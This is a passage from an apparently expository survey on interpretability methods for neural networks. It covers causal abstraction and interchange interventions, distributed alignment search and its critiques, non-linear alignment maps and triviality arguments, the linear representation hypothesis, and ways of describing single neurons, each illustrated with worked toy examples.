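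An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. The comparison depends on an alignment map, which says which activations correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. If τ is this translation, the condition is

τ(network after a swap) = algorithm after the corresponding swap

for every swap that the map covers. Real networks seldom meet the condition perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

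IIA = (swaps after which the two outputs agree) / (swaps tested)

Swapping activations is a stricter test than checking whether the network gives the right answers, since many different algorithms can give the same answers. It also avoids the main weakness of probes, which is that they can find information the network doesn't use. A probe can read b from the toy network's hidden layer, but swapping the part that encodes b never changes the output.

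Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that judged logical relations between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct labels, but a recurrent network with 46% accuracy did not.

### An equality network worked by hand

In their 2025 article on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues used a hand-built network in which a pair of neurons shows whether two inputs are equal. The full network takes four inputs and judges whether two pairs are alike in matching or differing, and it is small enough to check every swap. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

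- B₁ is true if x₁ = x₂.
- B₂ is true if x₃ = x₄.
- The answer is "alike" if B₁ = B₂.

Let each input be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one neuron in each pair is active, so p = h₁ + h₂ is the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the same for x₃ and x₄. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output neuron gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. The first two add up to the absolute difference between p and q, so the output is

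Y = max(0, abs(p − q) − 0.99(p + q))

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the final max | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Alike |

The alignment map matches B₁ with the pair (h₁, h₂), B₂ with (h₃, h₄), and the answer "alike" with Y = 0. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer, which an abstraction can leave out.

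With (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so Y = 0.01. In the source, (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source changes the first hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). This makes p = q = 1 and Y = 0, so the network outputs "alike". The algorithm gives the same output when B₁ changes from true to false, because both pairs now count as different. The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 swaps between the 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, for an IIA of 100%.

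Suppose we had matched B₁ with h₁ alone. If the base begins (0, 1) and the source begins (1, 1), copying h₁ does nothing, because h₂ still registers a difference. The network and the algorithm agree on 176 of the 256 swaps, or 69%. A neuron with no effect would score 50%, because the source and base have the same value of B₁ half the time. An IIA score therefore needs a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does.

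### Distributed alignment search

In trained networks, a variable often has no set of neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables that are spread across neurons. They illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

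h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output counts as "true", and only the input (1, 1) produces one, with a value of 0.08. A natural hypothesis is that h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. To test it, we copy h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). If the hypothesis is right, both variables should now be true and the output should be positive, but it is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which counts as "false".

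The hypothesis fails because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees (0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle). If we rotate it back, the first coordinate is x₁ and the second is x₂. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then restoring the rotation gives the hidden state for (1, 1) and the output 0.08, as the algorithm predicts. The network stores the two variables along separate directions, each of which involves both neurons.

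DAS learns the rotation from examples. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) writes it as z = Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix and each variable has its own block of entries in z. For each base and source, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. The experimenter swaps the block, rotates back, lets the network finish and adjusts Q to make that answer more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. When a variable occupies a single direction v of length one, the swap is

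new h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h comes from the base and h′ from the source.

Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find the rotation that revealed the psychologists' algorithm in a trained equality network. These are the highest IIA scores for its first layer:

| Variables in the proposed algorithm | DAS | Best group of neurons in a search | Neurons closest to the DAS subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
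| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The failure on the last row is reassuring, because it means DAS could not find just any variable in the layer. But the scores come from the swaps used for training, and each is the best of three runs. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA of small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because so many random directions were available. A high score in a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence.

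Their second test used a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes, such as "taxi" to "car". DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split this subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 98%. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original score could not distinguish a representation of the relation from a pair of word representations. When they searched the equality network's subspace for the identity of the first object in the same way, the IIA was only 51%. So a perfect IIA does not always determine what a vehicle represents, even on the view that content depends on causal role.

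Wu, Geiger and colleagues (*Interpretability at Scale*, 2023) extended DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and compared four algorithms that would solve the task perfectly. The two that check the amount against one or both boundaries reached an IIA of about 0.85, equal to the model's accuracy on the task. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single item, peaked at about 0.72.

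With random rotations, the scores were about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the boundary algorithms also improved much more over their baselines. This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the boundaries. The experiment doesn't show which of the two boundary algorithms Alpaca uses, but they are compatible, since one leaves the second comparison to the final step.

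DAS allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could align any algorithm with a network.

### A direction that works without being used

DAS looks for a direction that produces the right output when patched. Makelov and colleagues showed that the network might not use that direction in its ordinary computation. Their example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

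h = x·(1, 0, 1)

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = 2·0 + x = x

The input affects the output only through unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so patching either one alone doesn't change the output.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a source with input x′. The position along v changes from x/√2 to x′/√2, so the patch adds

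((x′ − x)/√2)·v = ((x′ − x)/2)·(1, 1, 0)

and the new hidden state is

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as if we had patched unit 3. For example, with x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

This works because a patch reads and writes along the same direction. Unit 1 differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes half of that difference into unit 2, where it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

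Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, which had seemed to play no significant part, and on the residual stream just after it.

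The effect of each patch was measured as the percentage reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model on average has no preference, and above that it tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The part of it that can affect the layer's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
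| The part of it that cannot | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |

In the MLP, patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer. Most of this effect disappears if the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output is removed. This part corresponds to unit 1. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so they ignore at least 2,304 dimensions in which such parts can lie. Makelov and colleagues could find an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

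The residual-stream direction is much more convincing. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later name-copying heads are most sensitive, whereas random directions would typically have about 0.03. All information passing between layers at that token also goes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch the way the input bypasses units 1 and 2 by going through unit 3.

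### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the toy network really does contain the pathway, and that it copies its input in more than one way. To see this, replace units 1 and 2 with the coordinates

u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and w = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Both equal x/√2, and the output becomes

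y = √2u − √2w + h₃ = x − x + x

Patching u replaces the first x with x′. On this description, u carries the input just as unit 3 does, but w normally cancels u's effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network allows either description. They reply that in a real transformer, a similar description would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it, which they find implausible. They also doubt that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a pair that cancels this perfectly.

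Wu and colleagues also object to the test that removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. The test reduces the direction for unit 3, which everyone agrees carries the signal, to (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this reduced direction with x = 1 and x′ = 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3.

This calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues' method patches along directions of length one, and rescaling the shortened direction gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so unit 3 passes. But the illusory direction leaves the same remainder, so it passes too. Because the toy network has only one output, this test can't tell the two cases apart.

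Wu and colleagues' objection to the experimental evidence is stronger. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task where the model's accuracy was 91.6%. They consider this a failure to find anything, and they warn that a measure based on the model's preference can exaggerate small effects. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects this large would reliably change the answer.

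When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The two groups agree that the residual stream, not the MLP, carries the position of the name. A researcher who required a high IIA would not have been misled here.

Makelov and colleagues also report patches that reliably changed a model's answer about a landmark, though patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction came from a single pair of facts, so it may only have made the model return the source's answer and would probably fail on other facts. Both replies suggest testing a direction on new examples and comparing its effect with that of patching the whole component.

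### States the network never reaches

The toy network's ordinary hidden states are all multiples of (1, 0, 1), but the patched state (3, 2, 1) is not. The experimenter must replace enough of the network's state at once to ensure that an interchange intervention stays among the activations that real inputs produce. Wu and colleagues' claim that these interventions do so "by construction" is true only under that condition.

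Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that combining coordinates from different inputs almost always produces some unnatural states if one tries enough combinations. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking one coordinate from each can give (r, r), which is outside the disc at a distance of √2·r from the centre. Only a box-shaped region with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

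Such states don't undermine claims about the network's behaviour if the unnatural part has no effect on later computation. In other cases, though, the patch can produce the expected behaviour through an unexpected mechanism. Grant and colleagues describe a network in which three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. On natural inputs from class A, only units 1 and 2 are ever active, and on class B none are. The experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages to an input from class B. The score rises to 0.5 and the network outputs A, but the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. The experiment appears to confirm that the direction carries the class, although the network never reaches class A this way on natural inputs.

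An unnatural state may also cause problems in only some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal that must normally reach 1 to produce a third answer, C. After the patch, any value above 0.75 produces C. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values would miss the problem.

As a remedy, they add a penalty to DAS training for patched states that look unnatural. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which the first variable has value u and the second has value w. The experimenter averages the natural states with those values to get a target t, and then penalises the distance between t and the patched state ĥ:

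penalty = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

Here cos is the cosine similarity. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was slightly higher (0.999 against 0.997). Alignments trained this way also worked better on groups of classes not used in training.

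The penalty reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways. The average can also be an unnatural target. In the equality network, (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) or (0, 1) when the first pair differs, so the average is (½, ½), a state that no input produces.

### When later layers compensate

Patching can also miss a component that matters. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of the correct answer and a later layer adds 1. If the later layer adds 3 when the first is removed, the logit falls only from 4 to 3, so the first layer appears to contribute 1 instead of 3.

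McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on other prompts and lets the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

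In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some later MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate through training with parts removed. On average, the compensation was only partial.

One explanation is that networks contain backups that become active when another component fails. Kevin Wang and colleagues had described such backups in GPT-2 Small, calling them "backup name movers". A backup may look irrelevant if the experimenter removes it while the main component still works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main components first, then looks for others whose removal now does more damage. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 Small, and the paper reports tests on eight other models.

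In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a network can appear to compensate for a removed component without any backup switching on. Suppose one component writes a signal s and a later one always writes −0.6s, so together they contribute 0.4s. Removing the first component also reduces the second's output to zero, so the total drops by only 0.4s rather than s. The second component appears to have compensated, but its output changed only because it had no signal left to oppose.

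To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They used four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. They paired each true statement with a false one and set these neurons to values on a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level. A constant opponent should change in a straight line:

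contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at the half-steps with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

Setting a neuron to zero can be a poor way to remove its signal. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, the neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −4 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. For the false statement, it corresponds to λ = 4, which quadruples the signal without reversing it.

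Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. Their results strongly suggest that constant opposition is common, but most come from one kind of true-or-false judgement. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the straight-line rule, so real backups may also exist.

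## How flexible the mapping from network to algorithm may be

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. An experimenter could instead use any invertible function φ to turn a layer's activations into a new list of numbers z, swap entries of z as before, and turn the mixed list back into activations with φ⁻¹. A more complicated φ might find variables that no rotation can. But if φ can be any invertible function, the search can almost always succeed.

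### A map that always works

The toy network shows how. It receives a and b, each +1 or −1, and outputs a. Consider an algorithm that reaches the same answer by a detour:

E = a·b, output = E·b

Because b·b is always 1, the output is always a. The network ignores b, so it plainly doesn't work this way. Now take a = 1, b = 1 as the base and a = 1, b = −1 as the source. E is −1 in the source, so after a swap the algorithm outputs −1·1 = −1. The network outputs 1 on both inputs, and swapping along a direction v of length one gives

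output = 1 + v₂² − v₁²

which is never negative. No rotation can therefore make the network match the algorithm.

A look-up table can reach an IIA of 100%. We number the four hidden states from 1 to 4 and give state k the code (k, k), where the first entry stands for E and the second for everything else. Either entry alone identifies the input, and so fixes the values of E and b. If the base is state 1 and the source is state 2, the swap produces the code (2, 1), which none of the four states has. We can let this code stand for activations that give the algorithm's answer, such as (−3, 1), whose half-sum is −1. There are only 12 mixed codes and infinitely many activations for each output, so we can do this for every swap.

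Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version. For any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, a map with perfect IIA exists if:

- the possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as sentences and digital images can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
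- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with some space left over in each layer;
- the network gives the right answers.

The proof works like the look-up table. A list of inputs produces at most countably many natural states, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so φ can give each state a code that any one coordinate identifies. A code that combines coordinates from different states then matches no natural state's code. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, a whole region of activations leads to each output, so there are always unused states for φ⁻¹ to assign to these mixed codes.

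Pimentel and colleagues rely on the second condition when they argue that a layer which loses nothing carries as much information as the input. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet this condition almost surely. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same hidden state in a network trained on an equality task. However, the theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from examples.

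### Algorithms found in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a non-linear map, a neural network that can be run backwards to recover its input. They first repeated the experiment in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With rotations, IIA for the comparison algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear map, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% on new swaps, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps scored higher as training went on.

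The second task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

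The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the task. The map probably does it for them. The list that φ⁻¹ receives contains information from both inputs, and φ⁻¹ is trained on a million swaps to produce activations that lead to the right name, so it can compute the answer itself and use the rest of the network only to output it.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The following formulas always give the same answer:

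(x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or (x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆)

x₃ = x₄ and (x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute the parts of the first formula and another to compute the parts of the second. In the layer trained to hold those parts, rotations scored about 100% for the algorithm each network had learned. For the other algorithm, they scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores did not show which algorithm a network used. The comparison somewhat favours rotations, because the training had placed each variable in a fixed group of neurons.

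Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form. If they allow any map, they have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its score. Probing has the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Neither control tasks nor description length settled how powerful a probe should be.

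### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers call this kind of problem a triviality argument. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. The philosopher Shagrir compares this with a claim John Searle made in 1992 about the wall behind him.

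Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A. A rock is always changing slightly, so at three successive moments it is in three different physical states, r₁, r₂ and r₃. If A means "r₁ or r₃" and B means "r₂", the rock has also gone through A, B, A. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* observes that a list of whole numbers could replace the rock, because the mapping only lists the steps of the computation.

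In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) answered that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The mapping for the rock covers only the sequence of events that actually occurred, not what the rock would have done from a different starting state. For computations whose states have several components, Chalmers also requires each component to correspond to its own part of the system. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) concludes that a system must then meet very demanding conditions to implement a given automaton.

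Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system implements the sequence of states that an automaton goes through over a limited time. Shagrir worries that some systems might implement several complex automata at once. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is narrower than Putnam's because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. But it applies even when the mapping meets causal requirements like those Chalmers proposed. Swapping activations tests what the network would do in other circumstances, and the contrived mapping gives each variable its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

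*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that matching effects under intervention don't reveal where a network represents each variable, and describes a stricter definition that assigns each variable its own block. The contrived map also satisfies this definition, because each coordinate of z can be any function of the whole layer. Requiring separate blocks therefore rules out very little until we decide which functions can define a block.

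### Prediction as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map passes the causal test, however contrived. Someone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts and change one variable without changing the others. They argue that it is hard to see what more we could want from an explanation of one fixed set of responses by one network at one moment.

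But researchers usually also want to predict, from a small sample of a network's behaviour, what it will do with other inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. An explanation based on a look-up table for shapes and faces would give us no prediction about arrows. If the child failed with arrows, we would conclude that the internal state we had labelled "same" meant sameness only within some narrower range.

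On this view, a mapping explains a network's behaviour well if it helps predict what the network will do in new circumstances. This seems better than banning complicated mappings, because some networks, and perhaps brains, may store variables in complicated ways.

The main evidence Geiger and colleagues cite is *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), by Huang, Tao and colleagues, who tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the models' internal variables. In a price-comparison task, for example, the new inputs might be in Turkish lira. One of their methods checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present, and the other makes predictions from their values. On unfamiliar inputs, both outperformed methods that ignored causal role.

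This is good evidence that finding a network's causal variables helps predict its behaviour, but Huang and colleagues used only linear maps. Their results don't show whether prediction can distinguish a genuine non-linear map from a contrived one.

The maps for untrained models had passed a test on new sentences, but the names in those sentences had also appeared in the maps' training data. In an appendix experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. The non-linear map then failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but remained perfect on the trained one, where a rotation also did reasonably well. Geiger and colleagues predict this result in their reply, and it shows that the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs.

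It is still a fairly easy test, since an untrained model's answers already show that it can't do the task. It would be harder to separate two algorithms that both fit a trained network's answers, like the two formulas above. Sutter and colleagues tested those maps only on new examples of the same kind, so we don't know whether less familiar inputs would have exposed the wrong one.

Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that contrived maps are hard to learn, and write that reversible networks could not learn them. In the equality experiment, however, the networks learned the maps for two of the three algorithms and failed only on the one that stores the identity of the first object. IIA for that algorithm stayed near 50%. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but reached no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million, so it was probably too small for such an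 intricate function.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, on the grounds that networks encode information linearly. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give one formal version of this linear representation hypothesis:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each c is a fixed vector for one of the concepts the activations encode. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have clarified that a linear feature can occupy several dimensions, as long as it adds and scales as vectors do.

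A simple sum has trouble with order. If the concepts are the digits 2, 1 and 7, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum. Zhang and McCoy propose combining each digit with its position first:

h = f(2)⊗r(1st) + f(1)⊗r(2nd) + f(7)⊗r(3rd)

Here f is a vector for the digit, r is a vector for the position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. They fitted such sums, followed by a linear map, to the hidden states of six small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences. When they replaced the real states with the approximations, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. The approximation was less accurate for large language models reading simple sentences, where it captured over 60% of the variation in activations. The approximation is still a sum of vectors, and a linear probe can read which digit is in a given position, so this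 refines the linear hypothesis more than it contradicts it.

One argument for the hypothesis is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums, which is also the usual reason for choosing linear probes. But a layer can combine several weighted sums to recover information that none of them gives alone. For example, two ReLU neurons can together detect whether a and b are equal, although no linear probe on a and b can.

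Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, offer a stronger argument, that a transformer's architecture makes linear structure necessary. Attention heads pass on information through linear maps, and the final layer turns the residual stream into logits with another. Suppose such a map lets the model read a feature as w·h, with the same result in every context where the feature has the same value. For two such contexts,

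w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", for instance, would have the same position along w.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem covers only features that a linear map can already decode, because Saurez and colleagues build this into their definition of a "communicable" feature. So it can't show that every feature a transformer uses is linear. They acknowledge that features used to decide where attention goes may not be linear, since that step is non-linear. MLP layers also read features non-linearly, as the equality example shows.

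Their own experiment shows the limits of the argument. They trained a small transformer to do division with remainders modulo 97, and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The MLP was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. With some random seeds, the network arranged its numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the linear probe also succeeded. So a linear output layer creates strong training pressure for answers to be linearly readable by the end, but this pressure is weaker for intermediate variables that only non-linear layers use.

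### Evidence or convention

Much of the apparent support for the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly comes from studies that looked only for linear structure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, notes that alignment maps are not unique and explicitly includes linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation. This definition is reasonable for comparing networks, but it can't be evidence for the hypothesis.

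Linear searches can still provide evidence about a network because they sometimes fail. Searches using rotations found no variable for the first object's identity in the equality network, and gave lower scores to the rival algorithms in networks trained on a known algorithm. A high score is therefore informative, but a low score is harder to interpret because the variable may be absent or may have a non-linear form. For transformations of images, *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) measures when a linear form exists instead of assuming one.

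Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of rotations followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy during training more closely than those of non-linear maps did. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because of this, but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

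*Parasite Features* (2026) confirms that restricting the map to linear functions is not a complete safeguard. A linear map can combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable an experimenter is looking for. More flexible maps make this more likely, and in one test the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps, along with harder tasks, when simple methods fail, because the variable may exist in a non-linear form. A high IIA from a flexible map is weak evidence by itself, so anyone who follows this advice will also need a check like the one with unfamiliar names.

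## Single neurons as the units of representation

Single neurons are the only candidate vehicles of representation that need no alignment map, because an MLP layer is already divided into neurons by design. This doesn't show that each neuron carries its own content. Many interpretability researchers concluded around 2023 that most neurons don't, but several groups reopened the question in 2026.

### How to study a neuron

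Experimenters usually begin by running the network on a large collection of texts or images and listing the inputs that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty passages all mention ships, the neuron may respond to ships. But people see patterns easily, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the top examples for random directions looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons. A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the collection, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT.

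Another approach is to build an input that excites the neuron. For an image network, the experimenter starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges the pixels:

new image = image + η × (gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels)

Here η is a small step size, and the gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the activation fastest. This method, called feature visualisation, can reveal a pattern that activates the neuron but appears in no picture in the collection, although the resulting image may look like nothing in nature. Words can't be changed in small steps, so with language models experimenters more often have another model write candidate texts and keep those that activate the neuron strongly.

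A third method compares the neuron with concepts that people have already labelled. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes Network Dissection, from 2017, as perhaps the first automatic way to put neurons in vision models into words. It uses images in which people labelled every pixel, and scores each concept by its overlap with the pixels where the neuron is highly active:

IoU = (pixels with both) / (pixels with either)

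IoU stands for "intersection over union". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses one framework to describe both IoU and a simpler score, the fraction of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, all showing dogs, in a set of images where dogs cover 125 pixels and animals, including dogs, cover 400. The simpler score is 1 for both "dog" and "animal". IoU is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.25 for "animal", so it penalises the description that is too broad.

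Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write the descriptions. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI gave one model the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and had it describe what they share. A model given only the description then predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the best of 20 candidates for each. They report that the descriptions match a human expert's on automated measures.

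All these methods examine what activates a neuron. Its output is simpler, because a neuron with activation a always adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its column of the weight matrix W_out. The input changes the size and sign of this addition but not the line it lies along, so an experimenter can check which next words w makes more or less likely. *ADAG* (2026) uses a language model to write two descriptions of each neuron, one of the text that activates it and one of the continuations it promotes or suppresses. Ablating the neuron then shows whether the expected outputs depend on it, subject to the earlier warnings about compensation and setting activations to zero.

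### Cat faces and car fronts

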